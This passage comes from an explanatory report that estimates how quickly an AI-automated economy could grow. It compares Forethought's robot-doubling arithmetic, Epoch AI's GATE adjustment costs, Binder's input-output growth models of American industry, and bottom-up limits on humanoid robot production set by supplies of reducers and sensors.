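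Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which converges to six years. Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite at that point. The limit would be two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and ten years if it doubled after every five. Starting from a doubling time of two years instead of one year would double all these figures. The first three doublings take half of the six years, so the starting speed matters much more than what happens near the end.

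Growth would hit physical limits before the six years were up. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, the power a human body uses. That many robots would be a billion times the number of humanoids ever made, or about 30 doublings, and would use roughly 600 times as much energy as the world does today. Doubling times might also stop shrinking. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines. All 30 doublings would take 7.7 years if robots could never double in less than six weeks, the doubling time of rats, and 16.5 years if the minimum were six months.

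Construction delays are a more immediate problem, because a learning curve tracks cost, not construction time. If every new machine takes a year to enter service, cutting the doubling time from a year to six months requires costs to fall to a quarter of their starting level, rather than the half that would be enough without the delay. Cutting it again to three months requires a further eightfold fall. The table therefore applies only if factories also become much quicker to build. Davidson and Hadshar add that factories, machines and infrastructure may get cheaper more slowly than robots do and hold everything else back.

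### Is the estimate too slow or too fast?

Some readers of Forethought's note thought it underestimated superintelligence. One argued that a superintelligent engineer would learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall faster with every doubling. A co-author replied that this would probably be a one-time gain. If superintelligence learned ten times as much per robot, it would learn as much from 10 billion robots as people would from 100 billion, and costs would fall at the usual rate after that.

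Even a one-time gain of that size would matter a lot, because ten times the experience is worth 3.3 doublings, which would cut the six-year limit in the example to 2.8 years. The reader still objected that ten-year-olds running a robot company would not just be a fixed distance behind Tesla, and might never make a working robot. The reader added that modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, where earlier people might have needed a thousand failures. The author agreed that people might reach a plateau that superintelligence would pass, and that a permanently steeper learning curve was possible.

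Other readers doubted that there would be a stage of large robots. A superintelligence might design microscopic self-copying machines in one laboratory within days, in which case factory doubling times would hardly matter. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this possibility. Living cells prove that such machines can exist, but we can't tell from them how many slow physical experiments it would take to design one.

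Other critics objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as demand grew. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. This record is good evidence that the world will not run out of copper. But it comes from economies growing by a few percent a year, when miners had decades to respond, so it is weak evidence that copper output could double every year.

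A solar-powered factory also cannot double faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make new panels, which takes very roughly a year with present technology. Faster doubling is physically possible, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double on sunlight within days. But the limit from today's panels would still apply at the start of a build-out, when the doubling time matters most.

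### GATE and the cost of haste

Economists often represent the difficulty of building quickly as an adjustment cost, the extra amount buyers pay when they expand fast and suppliers run short of parts, staff and factory space. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy with such costs for both AI chips and other capital. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital to give an average household the best lifetime consumption. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power.

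Let *x* be the capital added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The total spending, as a share of the value of the stock, is

ordinary capital: *x* + *ax*² / 2

AI chips: [(1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1] / (*χa*)

where *a* is a time in years, roughly how long expansion needs if it is to avoid serious extra cost, and *χ* sets how steeply costs rise for chips. The default values are *a* = 1 for ordinary capital, and *a* = 2 and *χ* = 4 for chips. They imply these average prices, as multiples of the normal price:

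| Capital added per year, as a share of the stock | Ordinary capital | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 39 |

According to Epoch AI's documentation, if spending in one year equaled the whole stock of ordinary capital, about 70% of the money would be lost to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%, so Epoch AI seems to have swapped the share lost and the share kept.

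The evidence behind these values is thin. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), bases the value for ordinary capital on studies such as one of the British economy between 1970 and 2000, which put *a* between about 1 and 3. A broader set of estimates ranged from 0.1 to 10. The two-year figure for chips comes from a study of 635 chip plants, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that chip supply must be much harder to expand than ordinary capital. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer explanation of the formulas. He also saw some value in having an explicit formula, because it gave people something to debate.

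Within the paper's ranges for *a* and *χ*, doubling the stock of chips in a year could cost anywhere from 2.3 to 156 times the normal price. Recent experience suggests that the default formula is too steep. With computing capacity doubling every seven months, and about 30% of chips needing replacement each year, as the model assumes, the formula implies an average price about 20 times normal. The model's normal price is that of an Nvidia H100, about $40,000, so this would mean about $800,000 per chip, which buyers were not paying. Suppliers may have been able to expand at lower prices because they foresaw much of the demand, so an unexpected surge could still cost more.

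For ordinary capital, the adjustment cost makes much less difference. The model starts with about $450 trillion of capital, including houses and roads as well as factories, and $110 trillion of yearly output, so the payback time is about four years, twice that of American manufacturing. If AI added no labour, capital would take about 6.2 years to double even if people invested all output, partly because each extra machine adds less output when there are no extra workers to use it. With no adjustment cost, it would take about 5.5 years. The main limit is how little the world's capital produces each year compared with its value.

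AI loosens that limit by adding labour. In the model's production formula, ten times as much labour raises output about 4.5-fold without any new machines. If people then invested everything, capital would double in about 14 months, or 10 months without the adjustment cost. The adjustment cost therefore matters more as growth speeds up, but faster growth is also further from the data economists used to set that cost.

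Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that with the model's default settings the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely, and the best level of investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. They then added three other obstacles: researchers who capture only part of the value of their work, investors unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change jobs. With all three in place, the economy still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They did not report testing the adjustment costs separately, so their results do not show how much of the remaining growth depends on those costs.

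GATE has a more basic limitation as a guide to build-out time. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI in the model can replace human labour in every task without needing a body, although in practice it would need equipment such as robots. Once there is enough computing power, physical work gets done without anyone building robots. The model is therefore more useful for studying how far AI could pay for its own expansion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who also reviewed it for Epoch AI, thought it handled the reinvestment of AI earnings in chip plants better than earlier models had.

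### Economic arguments against explosive growth

In 2021 Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 2.6 years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). The argument for it was that AI would let investors buy more labour, as they buy machinery, so a growing economy could keep expanding its own workforce. They weighed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

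The bottleneck objection says that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest, which economists call the Baumol effect. GATE makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of all tasks, and people move freely into the others. The economy's total labour input then rises by a factor of

(1 − *f*)^(1/*ρ* − 1)

where *ρ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The default is −0.65, which makes substitution fairly hard. Automating half of all tasks then raises the labour input at most 5.8-fold, and automating 90% raises it about 345-fold. If displaced workers cannot change tasks, the limits are 2.9-fold and 35-fold.

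Partial automation produces a limited gain rather than endless growth, but the limit can be high. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth in their simulations could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The limit still matters for physical industry. If cognitive work makes up half of all tasks and no robots exist, output from the same machines could only about triple, compared with the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed workers. Their estimate includes large gains from better management, which the formula behind the threefold figure leaves out.

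Another objection, from the Foundation for American Innovation, is that explosive growth depends on a knife-edge assumption. In these models, once AI can do all the work, output depends only on things people can accumulate, such as machines and computers. If doubling them all exactly doubles output, growth can continue at the same rate forever. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows, and if it rises by slightly more, output goes to infinity.

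This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite growth, but a weaker reason to doubt a fast build-out. Suppose land and natural resources account for a tenth of production and their supply is fixed. Output then rises with capital to the power 0.9. After capital has grown a thousandfold, each unit produces about half as much as at first, so growth from reinvestment is roughly half as fast. Returns would have to fall much more steeply to prevent the first few doublings. With a power of 0.7, the same expansion would cut output per unit of capital by 87%.

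Neither Forethought's estimate nor GATE includes regulation, which is harder to put into a formula. Davidson and Hadshar mention that regulation could affect how quickly AI-directed labour spreads, and that people may choose to stop the process, but they do not estimate either effect. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors' fear of future rules and taxes may be one reason actual spending on AI is much lower than the $25 trillion in their simulation.

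Economists' forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Disagreement about what AI will be able to do explains only some of that gap. In RAND's simulations, annual growth was on average only 3.8 percentage points higher when AI could completely replace human workers than when it remained a tool. An economy that went from 3% growth to 6.8% would double in about ten and a half years. The number of robots could still double every year for much of that time, because robots would start as a tiny part of the economy.

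## Input-output models of an automated economy

Treating all capital as one stock ignores what the capital consists of. The United States has plenty of houses, offices and shops, but none can make machine tools, which a build-out needs early. Input-output tables address this by recording what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners worried about war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise.

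An invented economy with only two industries, electricity and machinery, is enough to show how such a table works.

| To make $100 a year of | Electricity used up | Machinery used up in parts and repairs | Machines that must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0 | $10 | $400 |
| Machinery | $20 | $28 | $60 |

Suppose this economy consumes nothing and uses $20 of electricity a year to make $100 of machinery. Repairs to the power plants take $2 of the machinery and the machine shops use up $28, which leaves $70 of new machines. The existing machines are worth $140, with $80 in power plants and $60 in machine shops. The growth rate is therefore 70/140, or 0.5 a year, and if new machines go straight to work, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.4 years.

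No other mix of the two industries can keep growing faster. With more power plants, some electricity would go to waste, and with fewer, machine shops would stand idle. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum-growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it can, for any number of industries. It is the value of *g* in

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

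where *x* lists each industry's yearly output, *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* gives the capital each industry must have in place. (The example combines *A* and *D* in its two middle columns.) The equation fixes the best mix of industries as well as the growth rate.

### Four hundred American industries

In a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder makes this calculation for the United States. He uses government tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries, and official records of how much capital each industry owns and how fast that capital wears out. Every industry keeps its 2017 techniques, but robots and AI do the work of its employees. To account for their cost, he adds one industry that makes robots and another that sells computing.

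Each industry then buys computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robot bodies in proportion to the part of that bill that pays for physical work. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four workers, each of whom costs $70,000 a year. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers.

| How much the plants run | Growth rate if labour were free | Growth rate with robots and chips | Doubling time with robots and chips |
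|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 a year | 0.56 a year | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.0 years |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Every hour of the week without a stop | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces capital that has worn out. An economy that can manufacture its own workers has a reason to reinvest much more.

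Robots and chips barely slow growth in these results because they cost so little compared with the labour they replace. At present working hours, making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time to 2.1 years. A tenfold increase may be too small a test for computing, because Binder's central figure for the computation needed to match a human brain comes from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, with a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. When Binder posted the first part on the forum LessWrong, as *AI Industrial Takeoff*, he told a reader that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth strongly, but he expected the slowdown to be short because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

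Several corrections lengthen the estimated doubling time. Binder doubles the capital that mining needs, allows for a more expensive energy supply, and adds average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With plants running around the clock, the economy then doubles in 1.2 years. If people also consume a substantial part of the output, the doubling time is about 2.2 years.

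All these figures are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. To reach that mix, the American economy would have to raise machinery from 1.1% of output to 17%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. This shift accounts for the main part of the build-out time.

### A simple model of the first doubling

Binder first estimates the transition with a model that has only one kind of capital. Investors build an automated sector alongside the existing economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the maximum-growth rate *g*, and it also receives a share *s* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y*. The existing economy stays the same size. Then

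d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*) (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*. Substituting and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

US private investment in physical capital is about 13% of GDP, which Binder treats as a rough upper bound on *s*. He reports that the first doubling takes about five years at that level of investment and about twelve years at 0.1% of GDP. Setting *g* = 0.6 per year and *k* = 3 roughly reproduces both results.

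| Maximum-growth rate | 13% of output invested | 1% invested | 0.1% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.0 a year | 3.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.0 years |

The amount invested has such a weak effect because the sector soon pays for most of its own growth. Cutting investment from 13% to 0.1% makes the sector 130 times smaller at any given date. It needs about seven more doublings to catch up, and at *g* = 0.6 each takes about 14 months, so the delay is eight years. The growth rate matters more because it determines how long every doubling takes.

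The weakness of this model is that it leaves out the initial scarcity of machine tools. In the model, a dollar of diverted output always buys a dollar's worth of exactly the machines the new sector needs.

### The transition with 71 industries

Binder models the transition industry by industry to include the shortage of machine tools. He groups the economy into 71 sectors because the 398-industry version takes too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave a sector idle, but investment can't exceed the output left after current inputs, repairs and consumption.

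The planner's exact goal makes little difference. The turnpike theorem implies that a planner who wants as much as possible of any given product in the distant future should first move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, and switch to that product only near the end.

Binder holds household consumption at its present level because a planner who cared only about growth would stop producing essential goods. He also holds net exports fixed. The planner can therefore redirect only current investment and the output of new capacity.

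The two-industry example shows how this slows the start. Suppose the economy makes $100 of electricity and $25 of machinery a year, and households use $95 of the electricity. Repairs and parts use $17 of the machinery, which leaves only $8 to add to the $415 of machines already in place. The economy as a whole therefore grows by only about 2% in the first year, although its maximum-growth rate is 50%.

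If all the new machines go into machine shops and the power plants needed to run them, machinery output doubles in 2.3 years, but electricity output takes 7.6 years to double. The next doubling of electricity takes only 2.2 years, because by then the economy has far more machine shops. Putting every new machine into power plants toward the end would bring the first doubling of electricity forward by only about three months, which is consistent with the turnpike theorem.

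Binder finds the same pattern in the American data. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because the country now makes little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest of the sectors that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect, and power generation needs a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as his best single measure of the size of the economy, since everything requires energy.

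| Energy output, compared with today | Free labour, present hours | Robots and chips, present hours | Robots and chips, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In these runs, new capital starts working as soon as it is produced, and nobody's consumption rises. In the around-the-clock case, reinvestment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder does not expect any real economy to hold consumption down for that long, so he runs the model again with construction delays and a limit on the share of output that people reinvest.

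| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With a half-year delay and 50% reinvestment, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Binder's headline figure of about four years matches this case, but all the times in this table assume that plants run around the clock. Binder also gets 4.3 years with present working hours, but that result assumes no delay and no limit on reinvestment. With present working hours and a half-year delay, doubling would take longer than 4.3 years, but Binder does not report how much longer.

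Scrapping old capital does little to speed up growth. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not need. Binder let the planner demolish buildings and machines and reuse what they contained. Even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the value, the first doubling of energy came at most a few months sooner, because most existing capital makes things people consume and a house contains little that is useful in a factory.

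### Construction delays and the three-year mine

A delay slows growth even after the economy has reached its best mix of industries. If *r* is the growth rate with no delay and *L* is the delay in years, the delay formula from the whole-economy estimates becomes

*g* = *r* e^(−*gL*)

because the machines that start work today came out of the smaller economy of *L* years ago.

| Delay | Doubling time if *r* = 0.7 a year | Doubling time if *r* = 1.4 a year |
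|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| Half a year | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| One year | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| Three years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |

Making capital more productive speeds up growth less when delays are long. Doubling *r* halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by less than a third if the delay is three years. An AI that improved factories without speeding up construction would therefore increase the growth rate by much less than it increased productivity.

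The delay in the formula is shorter than the time from groundbreaking to opening, because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the first steel is committed six months before opening and the last machine just before it, so Binder uses an average delay of about three months. With delays of two years for structures and six months for equipment, his estimate of the maximum-growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which means doubling every year and a half. Construction records are a better source than a growth model for how long real projects take.

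A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion objected that mines take too long to build for raw materials to keep up with robots that double every year. The reader said that a new mine typically needs more than a decade of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson replied that even if each mine takes three years, the number of mines can double faster than that. If robots double every year, a company can start enough mines in each three-year cycle to multiply their number by eight. He added that this would take a larger share of the robots' labour, which he thought feasible because mines cost much less than the rest of manufacturing's capital.

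The formula supports him. Even if every kind of capital took three years to build, the economy would double in 2.4 years, because builders would have several overlapping rounds of projects under way. Binder estimates that mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment. If 4% of capital had a three-year delay and the rest had none, the doubling time would rise from 1.0 to only 1.2 years.

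But Davidson's argument requires someone to have started the extra mines three years before they are needed. If the threshold comes as a surprise, nobody will have started them, and for the first three years additional ore could come only from existing mines raising their output and from projects already under way. Binder's combined results do not test this case, because they include no delay longer than a year, even though metals are among the products his planner expands first. The time needed to open new mines is therefore a weak objection to yearly doubling in the long run, but a stronger one to a fast first doubling.

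### Testing the assumptions

In Binder's model, machines can do every task from the first day. He estimates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. As with the bottlenecks in *GATE*, this depends on whether displaced workers can change tasks. For example, former office workers would be of little immediate help if the remaining task were setting up chipmaking equipment. Binder also acknowledges that investors may be slow to redirect capital and that early automated construction may be slower than he assumes. But industry may shift toward automation before the threshold, which would shorten the transition. His model includes none of these effects.

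The ideal planner is a more serious simplification. The planner never builds the wrong factory, while real companies would have to guess which parts will run short, and many would guess badly. Limiting reinvestment shows the effect of investing less, but not of investing in the wrong things. The simple model gives a rough idea of how much such mistakes would slow growth. If nine-tenths of the 13% went to useless projects, but the automated sector itself stayed efficient, the first doubling would take 8.2 years instead of 4.5. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, fairly comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

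A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that arms races have no natural limit. Ordinary demand would also last for a while, because Binder estimates that raising everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

Assuming fixed techniques makes the growth estimate too low in some ways. An automated factory does not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that removing them raises the maximum-growth rate to 0.88 a year, even with construction delays. Binder then adjusts the model so that average plants perform closer to the best ones, machines are cheaper but wear out sooner, and cheap robot labour replaces some machinery.

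He also looks at American tables going back to 1947. The maximum-growth rate was more than twice as high then, because factories used more workers and less machinery per unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, some of those old methods would be worth reviving. Overall, he estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The case for removing offices is strong, but the limits on how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

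A change in energy supply could instead slow growth. In the fourth part, Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar panels. The economy's maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, so the doubling time rises from 7 months to 17. The power sector would need 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, compared with about a month for makers of machine tools. The solar case is the better guide if governments refuse to burn much more coal and gas, and it suggests that the four-year figure for the first doubling of energy is optimistic.

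Binder thinks very light solar panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could eventually take only days to generate as much energy as was used to make them. These panels depend on solar cells that companies do not yet make at scale, so they are a poor guide to the first few years. An economy can also fail to reach steady growth if its energy sources yield too little energy. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, shows how this could happen with oil or gas deposits that yield too little to keep opening new ones. Today's solar panels generate more energy than it takes to make them, so they would slow growth without stopping it.

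The tables record dollars, which stand in for tons of steel and kilowatt-hours. The general level of prices does not affect the growth rate. If electricity cost twice as much in the two-industry example, machine makers would spend $40 on it instead of $20, but producing $100 of electricity would take only $200 of machines, and the growth rate would still be 0.5. Dollars are a poor stand-in when buyers pay different prices for the same thing, or when one industry's entry covers very different products. For example, the 2017 tables combine gold and silver mining with iron mining, although iron ore is abundant and gold is not.

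Combining industries into larger sectors slightly lowers the estimated maximum growth rate, from 0.61 a year with 398 industries to 0.57 with 71, but it can also make the transition look too easy by hiding a scarce product inside a large sector. One reader suggested advanced chips as the most likely case, because chipmaking is a very complex industry with long lead times for expansion. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold growth back, but said he had not investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. A small share doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because a part that accounts for 1% of a robot's cost can still stop production if nothing can replace it.

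Similarly, national tables show what American industry buys, but not whether American companies know how to make all of it. This matters for Binder's estimate of the maximum growth rate, which treats the United States as a closed economy. Under that assumption, American factories would have to make the chips and components that the country now imports.

The long-run result holds up in other rich countries. Using coarser tables for 18 of them, Binder finds maximum-growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 and 1.0 years. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data are distorted. He could not find reliable figures for China, where he expects somewhat faster growth because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

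## Counting factories and parts: bottom-up estimates for robots

In a bottom-up estimate, the forecaster looks for scarce parts that a table of whole industries can hide. The forecaster sets a target, such as 10 million humanoid robots a year, lists the floor space, workers and parts needed to meet it, and compares each with present supply. The part whose supply is enough for the fewest robots is the binding constraint, and it limits how many robots today's industry could build. To estimate the build-out time, the forecaster also has to judge how quickly suppliers of the scarcest parts could expand, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

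### A billion robots from car factories

The simplest estimate uses only weight. Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from world output of about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots a year. Todd assumes half the capacity is lost in conversion, which leaves 840 million, and rounds this to a billion. He thinks car makers could reach that rate in under five years, given that they switched to making tanks and planes within a few years during the Second World War.

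Todd chose a billion robots because he expects buyers to want that many. A humanoid costs about $100,000, and he assumes the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production. Ten doublings would bring it to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that cost to become negligible within six years.

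Todd expects robot production to grow much more slowly if companies cannot convert car factories. If production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Tesla's car production grew faster than that in many years. He estimates that converting car factories would save about 12 of those 17 years.

Todd also posted the estimate on LessWrong, as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, where several readers objected to counting by weight because a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. One reader suggested allowing for twice as much processing. Todd accepted the factor of 2 but said it hardly mattered in an order-of-magnitude estimate. When a reader pointed out that people would still want cars, he similarly replied that half the factories could still make 500 million robots a year. Together, the two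 corrections reduce his unrounded figure to 210 million a year, still about 13,000 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

Correcting the average does not help with individual parts, however, because a press that stamps car doors cannot cut precision gears. A reader of Todd's blog argued that the suppliers around a car plant matter more than the plant itself, and that robots need much finer assembly and calibration than cars. The reader expected mass production to take 20 years, but gave no calculation. Car suppliers do have some of the right equipment. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (2026), humanoids share motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings with electric cars, but no similarly large industry supports force and touch sensors.

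Building a billion robots a year with 2 kWh batteries would take about as much battery capacity as the world now produces, which Denain and Rivière put at 2 billion kWh a year. A 2 kWh battery could run a robot for nearly seven hours at 0.3 kW, Todd's figure for Tesla's Optimus. Todd mentioned another reader's warning that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium output for batteries. That looks too high, because it would mean putting 20 kWh in every robot.

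Maintenance affects both the cost of robot labour and the supply of parts. A LessWrong reader noted that an average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, while one driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million. If a normal car's annual upkeep costs 10% of its price, upkeep for the heavily used car might cost 220%. Todd replied that his hardware cost estimates could be off by a factor of 2, and his essay allows 33% a year. Even 220% of $10,000 a year is only about $2.50 an hour, so there would probably still be demand for robots.

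The need for replacement parts is harder to dismiss. If annual maintenance costs 33% of a robot's purchase price, three years of maintenance cost about as much as the robot. If most of that spending is on parts, a large, stable fleet would need about as many motors and gearboxes for repairs as for new robots. This matters little in the first years of a build-out, when there are few robots to repair.

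### Production in 2025

Denain and Rivière count by part instead of by weight, and cover five kinds of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

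They trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

Counts of humanoids vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Bank of America's figure is about 20,000, according to Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). With production doubling every six months, the difference is only nine months of growth, so the choice of count has little effect on a completion date.

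### Floor space and workers

The floor-space estimate starts from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it could realistically make 60% of the target, or 6,000 a year, which is about 0.09 robots per square foot, compared with about 0.1 vehicles per square foot for car factories. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they equate to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

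This estimate assumes an output that RoboFab has not come close to reaching. At its current output, 10 million humanoids would need 1.4 to 4.7 billion square feet, or roughly 250 to 850 of those large plants. The car comparison makes the higher output per square foot believable, since cars are much bigger than robots, and RoboFab's output may be low only because it has few orders. But there is reason to doubt company targets. *Physical AI*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, notes that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014, but had 40,000 by 2016.

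Building a Tesla Gigafactory takes about 2,000 people, so 20 such plants would take 40,000. Running them would take another 40,000 if they resembled battery plants, or 80,000 to 120,000 if they resembled car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and scaling up at the same number of workers per robot would take nearly 800,000, though Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer workers per robot. Even 800,000 is small compared with the hundreds of millions of people who work in manufacturing, but none of these estimates includes the workers who make the parts.

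So neither space nor labour limits robot production to a low level. Factories mainly add a delay, which Denain and Rivière estimate at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

### Why gearboxes run out first

The reducers in robot joints, which trade a motor's speed for force, must have almost no play between the gears. Industrieanzeiger's *Nabtesco* reports that the Japanese manufacturer Nabtesco sells reducers with at most one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) of play. That much play in a robot's shoulder would let a hand 60 cm away move by less than 0.2 mm.

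| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that present output allows |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Small gears circle a central gear; carries heavy loads, as in the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducer | Discs roll against a ring of pins; common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducer | A thin gear flexes as it turns; fits in wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensor | Measures the turning force at a joint | 1.25 million |
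| High-resolution encoder | Measures the angle of a joint | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong push or pull | 1.5 million |
| Servo motor | Drives a joint | 4.5 million |

The world makes 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output in 2025. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, because the world makes 2 million a year and each humanoid needs four.

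The calculation for each type of robot assumes that it gets every reducer in the world. The ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies that each one uses four planetary reducers. On the trends that Denain and Rivière project, world production would reach about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year by the end of 2027. Together these would need 3.2 million planetary reducers, slightly more than present output. Suppliers would therefore have to expand to keep up with the existing trend, even without a demand shock.

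Other industries need the same parts. CSET notes that nearly all suppliers to robot makers also serve markets such as cars and aerospace, and may put customers there first because robot makers order many different parts in small quantities. If each of the 570,000 robotic arms made in a year uses two cycloidal reducers, 860,000 are left for humanoids, enough for 215,000 at four each. After a demand shock, humanoid makers could outbid the makers of arms, but factories use those arms to build cars, electronics and other robots.

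The supply figures are uncertain. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes 12 million strain-wave reducers a year, while Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) puts Chinese shipments for robots at only 1.4 million in 2025. The smaller number excludes other countries and other uses, so the two may be compatible. But if few of the other reducers are good enough for robots, strain-wave reducers could run out before planetary ones. The figure for cycloidal reducers may be too low, because Nabtesco alone planned capacity for 2 million a year by 2026.

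### How fast could suppliers expand?

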